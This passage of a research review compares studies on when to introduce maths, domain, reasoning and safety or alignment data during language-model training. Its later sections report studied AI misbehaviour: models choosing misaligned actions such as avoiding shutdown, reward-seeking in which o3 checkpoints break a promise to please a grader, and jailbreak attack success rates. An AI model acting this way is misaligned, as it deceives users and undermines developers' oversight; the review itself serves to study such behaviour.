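Two studies that both used linear learning rate decay still disagree. Bergsma and colleagues got a better result from one block of special data at the end than from an even mix. In the continuation experiments, with a 10% budget, the even mix did better, with a loss of 1.620 against 1.679 for pure mathematics at the end. One likely reason is that the special data differed, since Bergsma and colleagues' code-rich mix was still mostly ordinary text. Another is weight decay, which gradually erases the contribution of older updates. With the published settings,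 an update made at the peak learning rate fades over roughly 5,000 steps in Bergsma and colleagues' study, or about a tenth of the run. In the continuation experiments it fades over roughly 20,000 steps, twice the length of the continuation. Mathematics from the start of the continuation could therefore still affect the final weights, while the effect of early code in the other study had mostly faded. This agrees with Bergsma and colleagues' finding that the lowest point of the re-evaluation curve moves earlier when updates fade more slowly.

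A developer can also strengthen the effect of special data without moving it. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics, using the same learning rate schedule for all of them. They measured knowledge with MMLU and mathematics with GSM8K.

| Arrangement of the same data | MMLU | GSM8K |
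|---|---|---|
| Mathematics first, then knowledge | 31.8% | 0.8% |
| Knowledge first, then mathematics | 29.5% | 36.6% |
| Even mix | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Even mix, with errors on mathematics counted double | 32.3% | 38.6% |

The model had almost no mathematical skill at the end of training when mathematics came first, and it lost some knowledge when mathematics came last. Counting mathematics errors twice in the loss gave the best score on both tests. Each row is a single run, and the differences on MMLU are small for a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%. The gain over the plain even mix on GSM8K is much larger, at 10.9 points. Part of the advantage of placing data last may therefore come from giving it more influence on the final weights, which a developer can also do by counting errors on that data more heavily.

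## Early data and what survives later fine-tuning

Putting special data late in pretraining often gives the lowest loss on that data when pretraining ends. But developers usually train the model further, and each new phase can overwrite what the model learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The model may retain more of what it learned from the special data if it saw that data early.

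### Measuring what the model retains

Feng and colleagues built their experiments on early exposure around three phases of training:

1. Pretraining on general web text, with about 10 billion tokens for a model of 135 million weights and 20 billion for one of 1 billion. Some runs mix in part of the target data.
2. Post-training on the target data, which is either text about music or FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions.
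3. Fine-tuning on 200 million tokens of something else, such as chemistry.

With $w_{\text{post}}$ and $w_{\text{ft}}$ for the weights after the second and third phases, they measured the loss on held-out target data twice:

$$L_{\text{immediate}}=L_{\text{target}}(w_{\text{post}}),\qquad L_{\text{retained}}=L_{\text{target}}(w_{\text{ft}}).$$

In the first experiment, post-training repeated the music text until the loss on held-out music stopped improving. The models had already seen between 0% and 100% of this text once during pretraining. This early exposure made almost no difference to the immediate loss. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, models that had seen more of the music in pretraining had a lower retained loss. A developer who tested the models only at the end of post-training would have missed this benefit.

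The exposed models saw the music text up to one extra time. In the second experiment, where every model saw it exactly once, early exposure raised the immediate loss but still lowered the retained loss. The best split between pretraining and post-training is less certain. Feng and colleagues describe the retained loss as falling consistently as more of the data moves into pretraining, which would favour moving all of it, but they also conclude that it is best to divide the data between the two stages.

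Both experiments used a single learning rate for the final fine-tuning. A lower rate reduces forgetting but also limits what the model learns from the new data. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison over many settings and looked for the lowest retained loss at each level of loss on the new task. At 135 million weights, early exposure improved this trade-off in all four combinations of target data and later task. At 1 billion weights, it helped when the target was music or Tulu 3, a modern mix of instruction data, but made no noticeable difference with FLAN. The exposed models in these sweeps again saw more target data in total, so only the one-pass experiment separates the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of target data.

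At 1 billion weights, the ranking of the recipes appeared within the first 6% of fine-tuning and then stayed the same, so a developer might be able to test retention with a short fine-tuning run.

Feng and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified linear network, in which early exposure creates separate features for the target data that later tasks do not alter. They also looked for signs of the effect in OLMo-2 with 7 billion weights. They could not change its pretraining data, so they measured its loss on 50,000 instruction examples before post-training and treated lower loss as a sign of greater familiarity. They then fine-tuned the post-trained model on chemistry. Among examples that the post-trained model had predicted equally well, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. But an example can also have low loss because it is easy to predict, so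 this is weaker evidence for early exposure than the controlled runs.

### Repeating scarce data throughout pretraining

Feng and colleagues allowed at most one early pass through the target data. In specialised pretraining, a developer with a small private dataset instead repeats it many times during pretraining and then fine-tunes on it as usual. Experiments with a 1-billion-weight OLMo model used domain datasets of 300 million tokens each. Pretraining covered 200 billion tokens, of which up to 5% came from the domain, enough for about 33 passes. Fine-tuning used a tuned learning rate and continued until the held-out loss stopped improving, whether or not the model had seen the domain during pretraining.

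| Domain | Reduction in domain loss after fine-tuning | Saving in pretraining tokens for the same loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The smaller model, trained on domain data early, did better on proofs than a model three times its size that was not. Specialised pretraining also improved accuracy by up to 6 points on a mathematics test and 4 points on a music theory test, and it reduced how much general knowledge the models lost during fine-tuning.

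The likely reason is overfitting. When fine-tuning used only domain data, the held-out loss began to rise after about five passes. Mixing the domain data with general text during pretraining seems to prevent this, so many more passes are useful. The two models therefore saw the same examples but for very different numbers of passes. The comparison shows how to get more out of a scarce dataset, but not how much of the gain comes from introducing the data early.

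The benefit also depends on how unfamiliar the domain is. In an English-to-Japanese translation task, adding the translation data to pretraining lowered the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the ordinary pretraining text, and by about 5% when it made up only 0.1%.

Early mixing can do harm when the dataset is small. For music datasets of 3 or 30 million tokens, the gain shrank in longer pretraining runs and could turn negative, because the model trained on the same text too many times. With 30 million tokens, it was better to train on general text for 180 billion tokens and make music 1% of the last 20 billion. This late phase supplied 200 million music tokens, or about seven passes through the dataset. A 0.1% share over the whole run, the smallest early share tested, supplies the same number of music tokens but worked less well. With 3 million tokens, even the late phase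 caused overfitting.

The best share of domain data is also smaller in longer runs. With the full 300 million tokens of music, a 10% share gave the lowest loss in runs of under 30 billion tokens, while 2% was best beyond 240 billion. At 240 billion tokens, a 5% share means 40 passes through the music and a 2% share means 16.

### Replaying general data

If general text prevents overfitting during pretraining, it might do the same during fine-tuning. Developers already mix some of it back in, a practice called replay, mainly to protect general skills. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that replay can also improve performance on the target data. They trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens in total. Only 4 million tokens of target data were available, and they repeated these as often as was useful.

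Each gain is expressed as data efficiency, so a value of 2 means that the method without replay would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss. In the first column of the table, fine-tuning is a separate phase with its own learning rate schedule. In the other two, a single warmup-stable-decay schedule covers the whole run, and the baseline saves all the target data for the end.

| Target data | Replay in separate fine-tuning | Replay under a single schedule | Best mix of replay and early target data |
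|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Early target data brought a large further gain for instructions, a smaller one for mathematics and none for code. It also reduced the need for replay. When three quarters of the target data had appeared in the first stage, adjusting the amount of replay hardly mattered and could increase the loss. But replay cannot fully replace early data. In the experiments on specialised pretraining, making general text 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning data slowed overfitting, but models that had not seen music early still did worse.

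Early data lowered the loss measured immediately after training on the target data in Kotha and Liang's experiments, but raised it in Feng and colleagues' one-pass experiment. The difference probably comes from repetition. Kotha and Liang's models saw a tiny dataset many times, so concentrating it at the end risked overfitting. Feng and colleagues' models saw each example only once, so concentrating the data at the end was the most direct way to lower the loss.

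The learning rate schedule mattered far more than replay. When the mathematics data came at the end of training, decaying the learning rate over only the last 10% of the run, rather than the whole run, increased data efficiency about 28-fold. Using a single schedule also beat separate fine-tuning by a factor of 2.8 to 9.9, depending on the target data. Kotha and Liang therefore suggest that developers release a checkpoint from before the decay for others to fine-tune.

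They also tested replay on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion weights. It raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points on a web navigation task, from 32.9% without replay, and by up to 2 points on questions in Basque. These runs added the replayed data to a fixed amount of target data, so they also took more training steps than runs without replay.

Replay during post-training may also help the model retain the target skill through later fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues found this benefit in a model with 135 million weights, but little benefit in one with 1 billion. Dropout during post-training helped at both sizes. At 1 billion weights, combining early exposure, dropout and replay gave the best trade-off.

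### Reasoning data before post-training

Developers commonly teach models to reason step by step during post-training. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested whether reasoning data should be introduced earlier. They pretrained four models with 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens each. One model's pretraining data included no dedicated reasoning data. For each of the other three, 20% of the tokens came from a large, varied set of questions with answers, a small, high-quality set, or both. They then fine-tuned all four models on the small set.

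| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average score after pretraining | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, then twice as much fine-tuning | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The two columns use different benchmarks, and the tests after fine-tuning are harder, so the lower scores do not mean fine-tuning made the models worse. A further phase of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers, did not close the gap. After it, the model with both sets scored 56.7 and the one without reasoning data scored 37.9.

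Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning cannot make up for missing reasoning data in pretraining. However, the early data amounted to 200 billion tokens, while the 4.8 million examples in the standard fine-tuning phase would total less than 160 billion even if every one filled the maximum length. In the fairest comparison, the model trained on the small set in both phases scored only 3.3 points higher than the one that received twice as much fine-tuning, and it probably still received much more reasoning data. These results show that a large amount of reasoning data in pretraining is valuable, but they are weak evidence that the same amount would have been less useful later.

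The last two rows of the table show how testing too soon can mislead. Adding the small set to the large one did not change the average score after pretraining, but after fine-tuning the model trained on both sets scored 4.25 points higher. This resembles the delayed benefit of early exposure in Feng and colleagues' experiments. The harder benchmarks used after fine-tuning may also have revealed a difference that the earlier ones missed, and some of the gap could be due to chance because each data mix had only one pretraining run.

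### Learning a second language late

One possible reason early data might help is that networks gradually lose the ability to learn. People seem to have such a critical period for language. A second language becomes harder to learn after childhood, and adults rarely forget their first language even if they stop using it. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, looked for both effects in GPT-2 and RoBERTa models with about 130 million weights.

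The models trained on 600 million tokens of English and the same amount of German or Finnish, with six passes through each. In some runs, the two languages alternated from the start. In others, English began only after training on the first language had ended. The late learners did as well in English as the other models, or slightly better, on both text prediction and a grammar test. A critical period should have made their English worse. Extending training to 48 passes per language, which delayed English much further, did not produce a critical period either.

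The late learners had two advantages. They trained on nothing but English just before the test, and they started that training with a new optimiser, which may have restored a higher learning rate. The result shows that the models could still learn a new language well under favourable conditions, but it does not rule out a decline in their plasticity.

When the order was reversed, models that began with English lost almost all of it after switching to the other language. Continuing to mix in English prevented this loss. So these models, unlike human learners, had difficulty keeping the first language rather than learning the second.

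Constantinescu and colleagues could produce both human-like effects by making some weights harder to change after the first language. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss on the second language:

$$L(w)=L_{\text{second}}(w)+\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_i^*)^2,$$

up to a constant factor. Here $w_i^*$ is a weight at the end of training on the first language, and $F_i$ is its Fisher information, which is high for weights that strongly affect predictions in that language. A larger $\lambda$ preserved more of the first language and left the model worse at the second. A critical period can therefore arise from a deliberate limit on plasticity, but ordinary training did not produce one here.

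### When longer pretraining makes forgetting worse

Extending pretraining delays later training stages, and there is evidence that it can make a model more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from OLMo-1B's pretraining to follow instructions. Later checkpoints were always better before fine-tuning, but afterward the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored 2 to 3% worse on several benchmarks than the one at 2.3 trillion, and about the same as the one at 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this decline catastrophic overtraining.

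The checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so later ones differed in learning rate as well as amount of training. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more the noise increased its loss on general text. Up to a point, the benefits of longer pretraining outweighed this greater damage, but beyond that point more pretraining made the damaged models worse overall. The point came sooner with more noise. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

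Choosing the best learning rate for each model reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the 30-million-weight models, longer pretraining eventually worsened the loss on general text after fine-tuning for four of the six fine-tuning datasets. It also eventually worsened the loss on the fine-tuning task itself for two of the six.

These models were trained on extreme amounts of data for their size. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight, and the longest run of the 30-million-weight model reached more than 4,000. Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per weight. Larger models might show it with enough training, but this result does not establish that they would.

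Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, offer a different explanation, that the cause is learning rate decay rather than the number of tokens. When the rate falls, the model can move into a more sharply curved region of the loss surface, where fine-tuning causes more forgetting. They also fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion weights at several constant learning rates. At the same loss on the fine-tuning data, models trained at higher rates scored lower on general tests, and their internal representations had changed more.

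Springer and colleagues' small-model experiment does not rule out this explanation. Every run ended at a learning rate of zero, but the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, which gave the curvature more time to rise. A better test would compare short and long runs at a constant rate. Yano and colleagues did part of this. They pretrained models on 2 trillion tokens and found that those trained without learning-rate decay still performed best after fine-tuning. But they compared schedules at only one training length, so their result does not show whether additional tokens do harm when the rate stays constant.

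Avoiding learning-rate decay also helped when training included a midtraining phase. With a constant learning rate through pretraining and midtraining, the 8-billion-weight model scored 2.1 points lower than with the best decaying schedule before fine-tuning, but 1.1 points higher afterwards. The 1-billion-weight model went from 0.1 points behind to 0.8 points ahead. A developer who chose the schedule by testing models at the end of midtraining would have rejected the one that worked best after fine-tuning.

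The same problem can arise when developers choose the strength of a regulariser. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports results for nine versions of a 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, pretrained with every combination of three weight decay strengths and three learning rates, then fine-tuned on six reasoning datasets. At every learning rate, stronger weight decay gave better results after fine-tuning, and the model that performed best after pretraining was not always the best after fine-tuning.

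## When to introduce safety and alignment data

Developers usually wait until post-training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and act as a trustworthy assistant. Later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new data is harmless, such as mathematics problems. Since early exposure can make other kinds of learning more durable, several teams have moved safety data into pretraining, but only some compared different times for introducing it.

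### Starting at 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

The data that Sam and colleagues tested came from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), where using it from the first step cut the success rate of attacks on standard safety tests from 38.8% to 8.4%. An attack succeeds when the model complies with a harmful request. The data has three parts:

- Rephrased text. A language model rewrites harmful web pages, keeping the useful facts and explaining why the behaviour is unsafe.
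- Refusals. The most harmful pages become short conversations in which the assistant declines a request, gives a reason and sometimes offers a safe alternative.
- Harm tags. A special marker appears at about one in twenty positions in harmful text, so the model learns to predict the marker when text is harmful.

The tags make possible a safer way of generating answers, called SafeBeam. Unlike ordinary sampling, SafeBeam checks how likely a harm tag is to come next. It keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half for which the model assigns the highest probability to a harm tag.

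Each model had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 600 billion tokens. Three models began receiving safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of the run, and saw only text rated as safe before then. A fourth trained on safe text throughout and never received the safety data. Sam and colleagues tested the models after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included refusals, and after one further pass of training on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. They also tested them against attack prompts that a program had optimised for each model.

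| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Optimised attack prompts | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

After pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe, so removing harmful text could not replace teaching the model how to respond to it.

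SafeBeam usually worked best when harm tags were introduced at 0% of training. This could be because the model saw more tagged data, since the method depends on how well the model predicts the tags. More tagged data could also explain why a simple classifier, applied to the models' internal activity, separated harmful from safe text most cleanly when the tags had been present from the start.

The amount of safety data cannot explain the results under ordinary sampling in the same way. The model trained without any was the least safe, but the model trained with the most was not the safest. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from absorbing general, safe text first. However, four settings are too few to pinpoint the best time to introduce safety data. The error bars come from sampling each model repeatedly, so they do not measure how much a second pretraining run would have differed.

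In the abstract of the January 2026 version, Sam and colleagues conclude more broadly that earlier interventions generally produce more robust models. This fits most of the SafeBeam results and the tests after mathematics fine-tuning, where starting at 0% and 20% brought the clearest benefits. But under ordinary sampling, 0% was not the best start at any stage. Earlier starts made the models refuse slightly more harmless requests with SafeBeam, but not under ordinary sampling.

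### Documents about how AI systems behave

Besides handling harmful requests safely, developers want a model to act well when it makes its own choices, such as whether to accept or avoid a shutdown. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether training on documents about well-behaved AI systems makes a model behave better. They generated articles, lecture transcripts, stories and other documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and takes the aligned action, meaning the one its developers would want. In other runs, the AI in the documents takes the misaligned action.

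Their models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The synthetic documents entered in one of three places:

- Throughout, as about 1% of both pretraining and midtraining.
- In midtraining only, the last 9% of the run.
- In an extra 1 billion tokens after midtraining, half of them synthetic. Tice and colleagues call this the final 1%, although by token count it is about 0.2%.

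In each test scenario, the models then chose between two actions, one of which was misaligned. All models went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training.

| Placement | Synthetic tokens | Aligned documents, before | Aligned documents, after | Misaligned documents, before | Misaligned documents, after |
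|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

These rates are for scenarios that the synthetic documents covered. The pattern was much the same on 1,503 questions for which the team generated no documents.

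Before post-training, adding the documents latest had the largest effect in both directions, with less than a tenth of the data used in the runs that included them throughout. Specialized data such as code and mathematics is also often more effective near the end of training.

After post-training, the model given aligned documents throughout training had the lowest rate, but it was trained on eleven times as many of them as the two models given them only late in training. Those two used the same amount, and adding the documents in the extra phase gave a lower rate (15.2%) than adding them earlier, in midtraining (24.2%). The comparison doesn't isolate timing, though, because synthetic text made up half of the extra phase and only about 1% of midtraining.

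The difference between adding the documents throughout training and adding them at the very end also depended on the prompt. When the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were nearly equal, at 9.3% for documents added throughout and 9.4% for documents added at the end. In a second series, Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from the ordinary training data. In that series, adding the documents at the end did better without a system prompt (11.9% against 15.6%), but adding them throughout did better with each of three system prompts.

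When the model read misaligned documents throughout training, post-training brought its misalignment rate below that of a model that had read none. When it read them only late in training, its rate after post-training was about 10 percentage points higher than that of the model that had read none. Tice and colleagues suggest that early familiarity with bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But the amount of misaligned text again differed between the two conditions by a factor of eleven, and each condition had a single pretraining run. The misalignment rate of the model that read these documents throughout had also fallen sharply during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while it was still reading them as often as before. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this drop.

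Tice and colleagues conclude that late insertion captures most of the benefit, so developers can apply it to an existing model. This fits the results before post-training, where late placement was more effective. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) cites the same work as evidence that placing the data near the end is "somewhat less effective", which fits most of the results after post-training. Neither summary establishes what would happen if the early and late models were trained on the same number of documents.

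Brazilek and Tidmarsh's own experiment compared types of data rather than when to introduce them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that associate AI with compassion for animals. This model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

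### A persona from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, made the missing comparison between placing the same special text early and placing it late. A language model added a short first-person reflection to about 10% of the pretraining documents, commenting on each text in light of a constitution, a written list of values for the assistant. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and totalled 2.7 billion. Each followed a special marker for the assistant, and the same marker later introduced the assistant's answers in post-training. The aim was to have the model learn a consistent character, or persona, during pretraining, which post-training would then connect to the assistant.

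The main models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. One trained on the reflections throughout pretraining. Another trained on them only in midtraining, which in this study means the final stage, when the learning rate falls. To supply the same reflections at that stage, the team repeated the annotated documents but computed the loss only on the reflections. These two models learned from the same set of tokens in a different order. The team then fine-tuned all models in the same way, on 300,000 conversations written in the persona's style.

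| Outcome | Advantage of early over late reflections, 1.7 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | The same, 3 billion weights, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Safer choices in moral dilemmas | About 4 points | 19 points |
| Hard questions about the constitution | About 7 points | 14 points |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | None; late was equal or slightly better | None; late was equal or slightly better |

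A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request. Both placements made the models more resistant to jailbreaks than ordinary pretraining did. Only early reflections helped in the moral dilemmas, which were unlike anything in the training data. The models trained on reflections early also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while all the other models ranked learning and creativity highest.

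The late reflections arrived as the learning rate was falling, so the same amount of text produced smaller updates than it did earlier. This could account for some of their weak effect on values, but it cannot explain all of it, since the late reflections matched or beat the early ones on jailbreaks. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure strengthens the refusals that models learn in post-training. The larger benefit in the larger model is encouraging for early placement, but that model also trained on five times as many tokens, and the comparison covers only two sizes.

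The early advantage also depended on the style of the answers used in fine-tuning. When fine-tuning used the same prompts with ordinary answers instead of answers in the persona's style, the extra benefit in the dilemmas did not appear. Raising the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from 0% to 60% had little effect on the value scores but improved resistance to jailbreaks, mostly between 0% and 5%.

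Minder and colleagues then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Value scores fell for all of them, but the models with early reflections still scored higher than the others. On one set of direct harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2% for every model. So a developer who controls later fine-tuning can restore refusals with relatively few safety examples, regardless of when the model first learned to refuse.

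Some evidence suggests that models represent character traits early enough in training for safety and alignment data to act on them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. A direction for sycophancy taken after 12.6 billion of about 6 trillion tokens already made a separate, fixed model more sycophantic. This shows when a trait becomes detectable, but not whether data introduced at that time would have a lasting effect.

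In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues also inserted short reflections at regular intervals during pretraining, in this case about the safety of the preceding text. Their 1.7-billion-weight models became much more resistant to attacks, including fine-tuning. They compared the method with filtering and rewriting the data, so the comparison tests the content of the intervention rather than its timing.

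### When later training conflicts with midtraining

Alignment midtraining is attractive because developers can add it to an existing model. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) always placed the midtraining between pretraining and instruction tuning, so the paper did not test timing. It varied the amount of data (from 1 million to 1 billion tokens), the size of the model (up to GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion weights), and the training that followed.

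In the main setting, the model acts as a dispatcher who assigns crews to trading runs. During midtraining, some models are trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Each model then learns the task from 8,192 examples in which fairness and profit lead to the same choice, and is tested on cases in which they lead to different choices.

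After midtraining on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of the test cases. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with examples that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. The replacements contained 45,000 or 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures), less than 0.05% of the amount used in midtraining. The reverse experiment had a smaller effect, reducing profitable choices from 92% to 46%. Across three model sizes, changing the fine-tuning mix had more effect than large changes in the amount of midtraining.

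In conversation, the altered model could still describe the charter accurately and expressed support for it about as often as before. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have concluded that the effects of midtraining had lasted.

Even without conflict, the midtraining generalised unevenly. In one experiment, the fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two in 53% of cases after charter midtraining and in 19% without it. For a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, the rates were 37% and 26%. The benefit was smaller still when the midtraining documents described the two rules without demonstrating them.

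These results suggest that the last training a model receives can outweigh a much larger amount of earlier data. But they don't isolate the effect of order, because the later examples directly demonstrated the tested task, while the earlier data was mostly documents in another format. Baines and colleagues did not test the conflicting examples before the documents, so it is unclear how much their late position contributed. Most conditions also had only one run.

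Constitutional midtraining uses documents about the values a model should have. Baines and colleagues review several studies of it. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that it improved behaviour on new tests and that its effects could survive reinforcement learning. Cho and colleagues found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when the model had to resist pressure or conflict after fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects of alignment midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training. These findings concern how long the effects last when the data is introduced at one point in training, and provide little evidence about whether another point would work better.

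### What changes during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is often the last major stage of training, so it can overwrite what the model learned from earlier alignment data. It can also create new problems. A grader, usually a program or another model, scores the model's answers, and the model may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, even if its developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues measured this tendency at several points in one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training.

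Researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
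|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the pull of the grader's preferences tended to grow during the run, while the pull between other parties, such as users and developers, changed little. This suggests that the late checkpoint had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not to documents in general, though the size of the change varied by test.

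The trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Theories of how traits spread offer a reason why the two runs could differ. Suppose that $p(a)$ is the probability of an output $a$, that $s(a)$ measures how strongly the output shows some trait, and that an update multiplies each probability by $v(a)$. The average level of the trait then changes by

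$$\mathbb{E}_{p'}[s]-\mathbb{E}_p[s]=\operatorname{Cov}_p(v,s),$$

where $p'$ is the distribution after the update. This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait spreads if the outputs that show it tend to be the ones that training makes more likely, even if nobody rewards the trait itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a small table of 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of the actions. Traits that went along with this quality became more common, and traits that went against it became rarer.

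In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They verified it on different reinforcement learning pipelines and models. They aim to find interventions that remove the cause of a bad trait, so their work is primarily about what to change and secondarily about when to change it.

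A simplified calculation shows how timing could come in. Let $q$ be the share of outputs with a trait, and suppose that these outputs earn a constant extra reward $\Delta$. If each update raises the probability of an output in proportion to its reward advantage, then

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=c\,\Delta\,q(1-q), \qquad \ln\frac{q(t)}{1-q(t)}=\ln\frac{q(0)}{1-q(0)}+c\,\Delta\,t,$$

where $c$ sets the speed of learning. A trait that starts at 1% reaches 50% after a time of about $4.6/(c\Delta)$. If earlier training has reduced it to 0.1%, this takes $6.9/(c\Delta)$, or half as long again. The earlier intervention has delayed the trait without preventing it. Correcting the reward so that $\Delta=0$ stops the growth, but leaves the trait at the level it has reached, so an early correction is better than a late one. And if two strategies always earn the same reward, the starting proportions persist, and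 data from before reinforcement learning decides between them.

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training can let reward-seeking become dominant even when it starts out very rare. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* focuses instead on the state of the model before reinforcement learning, and on "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which behaviour that is already common gains the most.

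Midtraining had less effect when Baines and colleagues taught the dispatcher task to a Gemma model by reinforcement learning instead of supervised examples. They again used cases in which the charter and profit agreed, so both motives should have earned the same reward, and midtraining should have determined which one the model learned. Midtraining made a difference of 34% with supervised examples but only 8% with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, where the models came to favor profit. One possible reason is that the charter is harder to apply than a price comparison, so a model that tries to follow it makes more mistakes and earns less reward.

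None of this shows when to intervene in a reinforcement learning run. Højmark and colleagues used the documents to measure each checkpoint and did not continue the run afterwards. Their result gives a reason to look for reward-seeking early, before it becomes strong, but an early correction might fade over the remaining steps. To find out when to intervene, someone would have to make the same correction at several checkpoints, continue each run to the same final step and compare the final models.

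### Why the studies disagree

Three of the studies moved safety or alignment data within pretraining, and they reached different conclusions about the best time.

| Study | Amount of special data | Measured outcome | Best timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | Larger with an earlier start | Harmful answers, ordinary sampling | From 20% or 60% |
| | | Harmful answers, SafeBeam | Usually from 0% |
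| Tice and colleagues | Eleven times larger when spread throughout | Misaligned choices before post-training | At the very end |
| | | Misaligned choices after post-training | Throughout or at the very end |
| Minder and colleagues | Equal | Choices in moral dilemmas | From the first token |
| | | Resistance to jailbreaks | At the end, by a small margin |

In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the model that does better on the test of values does worse on the test of jailbreak resistance. Refusing a harmful request is a fairly narrow behaviour, which post-training already teaches and a few recent examples can strengthen. Choosing well in an unfamiliar dilemma may depend on associations that a model has to form across many kinds of text. If so, developers would need to time each kind of safety data separately.

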